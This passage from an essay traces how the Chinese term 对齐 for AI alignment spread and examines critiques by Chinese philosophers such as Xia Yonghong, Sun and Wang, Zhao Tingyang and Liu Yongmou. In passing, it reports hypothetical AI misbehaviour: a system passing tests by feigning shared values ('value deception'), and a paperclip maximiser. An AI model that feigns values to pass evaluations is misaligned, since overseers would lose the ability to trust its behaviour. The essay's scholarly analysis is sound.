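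Murphy translates "AI alignment" as AI对齐 without an alternative or comment, though elsewhere in the list he marks doubtful translations as tentative and adds notes on terms that need explaining. He apparently considered AI对齐 a straightforward equivalent, at a time when translators of OpenAI's texts into Chinese had not yet settled on one word.

CSET has no authority over Chinese usage. In China, that authority belongs mainly to 全国科学技术名词审定委员会 (Quánguó kēxué jìshù míngcí shěndìng wěiyuánhuì, "national committee for examining and approving scientific and technical terms"), which publishes approved Chinese terms for each science. The China Computer Federation, 中国计算机学会 (Zhōngguó jìsuànjī xuéhuì, "Chinese computing society"), also publishes recommended terms in its field. No entry for 对齐 in the AI sense has been found in either body's published terms.

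An entry for "AI alignment" or "value alignment", with a definition and a year, would be clear evidence that a Chinese authority had approved the term, whereas a bare entry for "alignment", like the one in the Taiwanese education ministry's list, would not. Even the fuller entry would be little evidence of where the term came from, because terminology committees usually choose among words that specialists already use. A note explaining why a committee preferred 对齐 to alternatives such as 校准 (jiàozhǔn, "calibrate") or a form of 一致 would be more valuable to historians, because none of the early translators wrote down their reasoning.

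## Chinese philosophers on whether the word fits

By early 2024, 对齐 (duìqí, "line up level with") was a familiar term in China, and several philosophers and a researcher at Tencent have since objected to the word or to what it implies. Xia Yonghong and the Tencent researcher proposed other expressions. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue kept 对齐 but argued that it implies a balance between two sides and that AI developers ignore this balance. Ordinary Chinese usage doesn't support their reading of the word, because 对齐 doesn't specify which side has to move.

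### Whether 对齐 implies balance

Sun and Wang write that the concept of 对齐 本就内嵌了结构平衡的意涵 (běn jiù nèiqiàn le jiégòu pínghéng de yìhán, "has had the meaning of structural balance embedded in it all along"). They think developers have lost this balance by treating values as something that only people pass to machines. They cite no dictionary and give no example to support their claim about the word.

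The sentences below are invented but typical of everyday use.

| Sentence | Literal English | What has to move |
|---|---|---|
| 把两张纸对齐 (bǎ liǎng zhāng zhǐ duìqí) | line up the two sheets of paper | either sheet, or both |
| 把标题跟正文对齐 (bǎ biāotí gēn zhèngwén duìqí) | line the heading up with the body text | the heading |
| 文字向左对齐 (wénzì xiàng zuǒ duìqí) | the text lines up towards the left | the text, since the margin is fixed |
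| 我们对齐一下进度 (wǒmen duìqí yíxià jìndù) | let us line up our progress a bit | either colleague, or both |
| 桌子没对齐 (zhuōzi méi duìqí) | the tables have not lined up | the sentence doesn't specify |

When 对齐 is used with 跟 (gēn, "with") or 向 (xiàng, "towards"), the preposition normally introduces the standard, which stays fixed. Without a preposition, either side may move. So 对齐 can mean mutual adjustment, as it often does in offices, or bringing one thing level with a fixed standard, as it does in word processors.

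The modifiers that writers add also show that 对齐 doesn't require both sides to adjust. If it did, 单向对齐 (dānxiàng duìqí, "one-way lining-up") would be a contradiction, but Xia uses that phrase for machine ethics adapting to human ethics, and Sun and Wang themselves write 单向度的价值对齐 (dānxiàngdù de jiàzhí duìqí, "one-directional value lining-up"). "Two-way alignment" isn't a contradiction either, since Song-Chun Zhu's group had "bidirectional" value alignment in the title of its 2022 paper.

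Sun and Wang are right that the result of lining things up is symmetrical. If a heading is level with the text, the text is also level with the heading. But they infer from this how the two sides should have become level and what standing each should have. That doesn't follow, because two things can end up level when only one of them has moved, as when someone hangs a picture level with a door frame.

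Other philosophers who use 对齐 take humans as the standard. In *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* ("Rénjī duìqí wèntí" duì DeepSeek tíchū de zhéxué tiǎozhàn, "The philosophical challenge that the 'human-machine lining-up problem' poses to DeepSeek"), Xu describes 机器的行为 (jīqì de xíngwéi, "the behaviour of machines") as having to line up with human behaviour. Xia calls human values the 标的 (biāodì, "target") of alignment.

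### Reverse value alignment

Sun and Wang's own term 逆向价值对齐 (nìxiàng jiàzhí duìqí, "reverse value lining-up") also counts against their reading, since it makes machines adapting to people the normal direction. They describe three stages by which people come to align with AI instead:

1. In 价值欺骗 (jiàzhí qīpiàn, "value deception"), a system passes tests by appearing to share human values, or a company advertises a product as ethical without proper checks. People lower their guard.
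2. In 主权让渡 (zhǔquán ràngdù, "handing over sovereignty"), users phrase their questions to suit the machine, begin to think in its terms and consult it on moral matters.
3. In 逆向殖民 (nìxiàng zhímín, "reverse colonisation"), people come to treat whatever a computer can calculate as important and neglect the rest. The machine doesn't need to intend this.

Sun and Wang compare the process to Hegel's account of a master who comes to depend on his slave. Humans would nominally remain in charge but rely on AI for their judgements.

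Their evidence is thin. For the first stage they cite a study in which people judged deception by AI about as severely as deception by humans. The study measured people's attitudes and does not show whether AI systems deceive anyone. As for the second stage, someone who rewords a question for a chatbot has changed a habit but not necessarily a value. To show a change in values, researchers would have to compare people's moral judgements before and after long use of AI, preferably with those of similar people who had not used it.

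Sun and Wang propose aligning three other things before values. 主体身份对齐 (zhǔtǐ shēnfèn duìqí, "subject-identity lining-up") means treating AI, at least in theory, as a party equal to humans. 认知基础对齐 (rènzhī jīchǔ duìqí, "cognitive-foundation lining-up") means giving it a body and senses, so that it can learn values as people do. 生命周期对齐 (shēngmìng zhōuqī duìqí, "life-cycle lining-up") means making it finite. Designers could build in a function that gradually lowers a system's performance until it stops working, and also cap its abilities, computing power and social influence.

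Only the change in status requires people to do anything. Otherwise, designers alter machines to resemble humans while humans stay as they are, which is the one-way adjustment that Sun and Wang criticise. If they answered that the final balance matters, rather than who changed to reach it, their objection to the direction would no longer hold, because ordinary value alignment also aims for agreement at the end.

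### Xia's alternative, value symbiosis

Xia would replace 价值对齐 (jiàzhí duìqí, "value lining-up") with 价值共生 (jiàzhí gòngshēng, "value symbiosis") for machines that have purposes of their own. His article appeared in January 2025, but the journal had received it on 2 March 2024. The argument has four steps:

1. A machine may fail to do what people want because it is too stupid to understand them, or because it understands them and pursues its own aims. Xia uses 价值对齐 for the problem of understanding and 价值共生 for the problem of independent aims.
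2. Designers can't solve the problem of understanding with rules, texts or rewards alone. Much of what people know is unwritten skill, such as how far to stand from a stranger in a lift or how to move a patient gently.
3. People can tell which facts matter because they have vulnerable bodies with needs. A machine would therefore need a fragile body of its own, which it had to keep going.
4. Such a machine would develop its own values, so nobody could simply install human ones. People would have to find a way of living with it.

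For the second step, Xia retells a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch a battery from a room that contains a time bomb, but both are on the same trolley, so the robot wheels out the bomb as well. An improved robot works out the consequences of each action, including irrelevant ones such as changes to the colour of the room, and is still calculating when the bomb goes off. A third robot can separate relevant from irrelevant consequences, but it has so many to sort that it also runs out of time.

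Xia bases symbiosis on two principles. Under 相互受益 (xiānghù shòuyì, "mutual benefit"), people and machines avoid competing for the same resources, and each supplies what the other lacks. For instance, machines might prefer deserts, and people might generate their electricity. Under 相互承认 (xiānghù chéngrèn, "mutual recognition"), each side values the other for its own sake and not only for its usefulness. Xia considers this necessary because people fight over religion and politics even when no resources are at stake.

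The best reply to Xia is that his solution creates the problem it then has to solve. Machines acquire independent values in the fourth step only because designers gave them needs in the third, and designers who feared hostile values could leave those needs out. Xia partly concedes this when he describes an 创新-风险螺旋 (chuàngxīn-fēngxiǎn luóxuán, "innovation-risk spiral"), in which each innovation removes one risk and introduces another. He also declines to choose between alignment and symbiosis, because he thinks they suit different stages of technology.

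Another problem with his safeguards is that human designers, acting for human safety, would have to make the machines prefer deserts and stop them from learning to produce everything they need. Symbiosis would therefore begin with one-way alignment. The second step is also weaker for lifts than for nursing, because people complain in writing about strangers who stand too close, and a language model can learn from those complaints.

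共生 doesn't guarantee a fair relationship either. Biologists often use "symbiosis" broadly enough to include parasitism, so Xia has to add mutual benefit as a separate principle.

The contrast between symbiosis and alignment also appears in English. Xia cites an English article by Friederich with "Symbiosis, Not Alignment" in its title. In China, Yan Hongxiu (闫宏秀) and Li Yang (李洋) had already put 共生 ("symbiosis") in the title of a 2024 article on deceptive value alignment. Yan kept the older word too, however, and asks in the lecture slides *Alignment and AI Safety* what people are doing 在通往对齐的路上 (zài tōngwǎng duìqí de lùshang, "on the road to lining-up").

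### Zhao Tingyang's objection to human values

Zhao Tingyang (赵汀阳), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, objects to human values as the standard for alignment, but not to the direction of alignment. He thinks human values are dangerous, so machines that matched them would be dangerous too.

The argument comes from a talk at Tsinghua University's Fangtang Forum. Li (2025) reported in China Youth Daily that Zhao was on the guest list for the event on 23 June 2025. According to a social media post by nfultz (2026), the news site The Paper published an edited transcript on 4 July, titled 人工智能的伦理与思维之限 (Réngōng zhìnéng de lúnlǐ yǔ sīwéi zhī xiàn, "The limits of AI's ethics and thinking"). The post includes an English translation of the relevant passage, with "align" in quotation marks. Zhao probably used 对齐, but his Chinese wording is unconfirmed.

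In the English passage, Zhao describes human nature as selfish, greedy and cruel, and notes that almost all religions tell people to restrain their desires. An AI system that imitated people could acquire the same faults. If it didn't, it would lack the selfish genes of living things and would be closer to the legendary being whose nature is fundamentally good. Zhao concludes that alignment carries a risk of "human species suicide".

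Zhao's argument conflates what people do with what they value. Religious restraint is a human value, so his example shows that people have standards better than their conduct, and developers could align a system with those standards. His objection is stronger against methods that infer values from behaviour, because someone has to tell the system which behaviour to ignore.

A machine without selfish genes may still be harmful. Nick Bostrom's imaginary paperclip maker, which Xia also discusses, turns all available resources into paperclips. It isn't greedy or cruel, but its goal is badly chosen and gives it no reason to spare anything else.

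Xu offers a way to decide which human attitudes to keep. He distinguishes 前见 (qiánjiàn, "prior view"), the assumptions people bring from their culture, from 偏见 (piānjiàn, "prejudice"). A prior view becomes a prejudice when someone clings to it despite striking counterexamples. Xu's test concerns how a person or machine handles evidence, so designers would not need a list of forbidden opinions. It would miss some faults on Zhao's list, though, because a person can be cruel without getting any facts wrong.

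Zhao had written about superintelligence before, and Ding translated one of his earlier essays into English in *The Bostrom of China*. Xia also borrowed Zhao's idea of 跨主体性 (kuà zhǔtǐxìng, "trans-subjectivity"), a shared basis for understanding between different communities, and applied it to relations between people and machines.

### Liu Yongmou's critique of January 2024

The "Professor Liu" whose critique of AI alignment circulates in English is Liu Yongmou (刘永谋), not the psychologist Liu Chao. Xia's reference list gives the critique's title as AI对齐是一种危险的尝试 (AI duìqí shì yì zhǒng wēixiǎn de chángshì, "AI lining-up is a dangerous attempt"). The critique appeared on page 6 of 社会科学报 (Shèhuì kēxué bào, "Social sciences newspaper") on 25 January 2024.

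Liu's own text has not been found. A blog post by someone who works on AI models, *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment*, later machine-translated into English, includes a GPT-4 summary of it. The blogger links to a copy on the newspaper's WeChat account with a different title, roughly "What is 'AI alignment'? And is it necessary?" It is probably the same article, because the summary ends by calling alignment a potentially very dangerous attempt.

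According to the summary, Liu asks what AI should align with, since human values differ and change. Some machines may need a different standard; a robot pet, for example, should resemble a dog, not a person. He also doubts the methods of alignment. A system that imitates people may copy irrelevant behaviour, while one that reasons from data may misjudge people who act irrationally and can't take responsibility for irreversible mistakes. If people still try to make machines follow human rules, they may end up arranging their own lives to suit the machines. Liu concludes that only humans should make rules, and that they should stop developments likely to harm people.

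The robot pet is a weak example. Its buyer wants something that behaves like a dog, so the designer models it on dogs to satisfy a person. GPT-4's comments in the blog post include a better general reply, that an aligned system can ask for guidance when unsure and leave the decision to people. This doesn't fully answer Liu's worry about people adapting to machines, because a city council could leave every decision about driverless cars to people and still rebuild its streets to suit the cars.

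The blogger's main complaint is that Liu has no consistent definition of alignment. Liu does quote an explanation from Brian Christian's book, the same sentence that Xia and Sun and Wang quote. The English version of the post apparently confuses the book with Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. The blogger proposes six levels of alignment, from programs that follow handwritten rules to a form of reason that humans cannot understand. At the top level, the machine would have to explain itself in terms that people could follow. The blogger calls this a reversal of alignment, although the machine would still be the one adapting.

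### Value alignment as a "pseudo-concept"

Wang Huanchao of the Tencent Research Institute rejects both halves of the term "value alignment". His essay dates from 2026, since he cites a paper from that February and says he wrote a 2019 article seven years earlier. The translator's notes on the English version mention incidents involving OpenAI and the website Hugging Face that became public in July 2026. The Chinese original is still unidentified, but its title was probably some form of 伪概念 (wěi gàiniàn, "false concept").

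Wang argues against "value" first by citing Isaiah Berlin's view that ultimate values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. He concludes that engineers can't combine them into one target. He also argues that humanity has no elected spokesperson, and he calls it "value ghostwriting" when a few American companies write rules for AI in humanity's name.

He objects to "alignment" on the grounds that humans and AI influence each other. He cites an MIT study that reportedly followed 4,200 users for 18 months and found their ideas of good writing converging toward the AI systems' mild style. He gives no title for the study, and a change of taste in prose is quite different from a change in moral values. Even if the finding is correct, it describes AI's effect on its users, and developers can acknowledge that effect and still want machines to meet a human standard.

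Wang would replace alignment with "deliberation", in which the people affected repeatedly discuss what AI should do. He argues that alignment assumes a target already exists, while deliberation produces one. He also wants companies to disclose who wrote their rules and how much money and computing power they spend on alignment. If they don't, he suspects their work is "alignment theatre", which calms the public without reducing the risk.

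Deliberation alone isn't enough, however. Once people have agreed on a rule, someone still has to make the system follow it, which is what most researchers mean by alignment. Wang's proposal deals with who sets the standard. The translator thought the charge of theatre was too harsh on researchers who do real work, and doubted that governments could wait for dangers to appear before making policy.

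In *The goal of AI value alignment*, Gan and Peng (2026) answer the claim that nobody can define a common target. They propose 自然正义 (zìrán zhèngyì, "natural justice"), a rule for people who deal with each other repeatedly. Each party cooperates in the first round, then rewards cooperation and punishes betrayal, but makes amends if it betrayed the other. Gan and Peng reach this rule by looking for an overlap among the world's moral views, imagining people who don't know their own position in society, and using a thought experiment about collective choice.

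Their rule is definite enough to refute the claim that no common target is conceivable, but it is less clear that the rule covers what people care about. For example, the household robot that cooked the cat had not betrayed another player, and the cat was not a player in the game.

### What the objections show about spread

Liu's newspaper headline is the earliest of these objections with a firm date. It appeared only 14 months after ChatGPT's release and includes AI对齐 without an explanation, so the editors expected their academic readers to recognise the term. The WeChat title includes the question of what AI alignment is, which suggests that they expected online readers to be less familiar with it.

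The later critics also treat the idea as established. Xia calls value alignment the 主导范式 (zhǔdǎo fànshì, "dominant paradigm") in AI ethics, and Sun and Wang use almost the same words. Wang Huanchao defended the concept in an article about two years before rejecting it. These critics may exaggerate its dominance, since they have more to gain from attacking a leading idea.

The idea of reverse alignment is a clearer sign of change. In a 2023 article on how AI's ethics might reshape human ethics, Su Chensheng (苏晨生) called the process 反向建构 (fǎnxiàng jiàngòu, "reverse construction"). In 2026 Sun and Wang, who cite that article, described much the same worry as a kind of 对齐.

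The early rivals to 对齐, such as 价值归属 (jiàzhí guīshǔ, "value belonging") and forms of 一致 (yīzhì, "consistent"), were attempts to translate "alignment". Newer rivals such as 共生 name a different idea. Xia's title goes from 价值对齐 to 价值共生, so he needed the established term for the idea he wanted to leave behind.

At least part of the apparent agreement among Chinese critics probably comes from one article, by Xia. Sun and Wang published in the same journal and cite him. Their quotation from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also matches Xia's paraphrase almost word for word, but it lacks 如何 (rúhé, "how"). Xia's paraphrase is about how an agent acting in the world can know which facts are relevant. Without 如何, the sentence means that an agent can know this only when it acts in the world. Sun and Wang most likely took the quotation from Xia.
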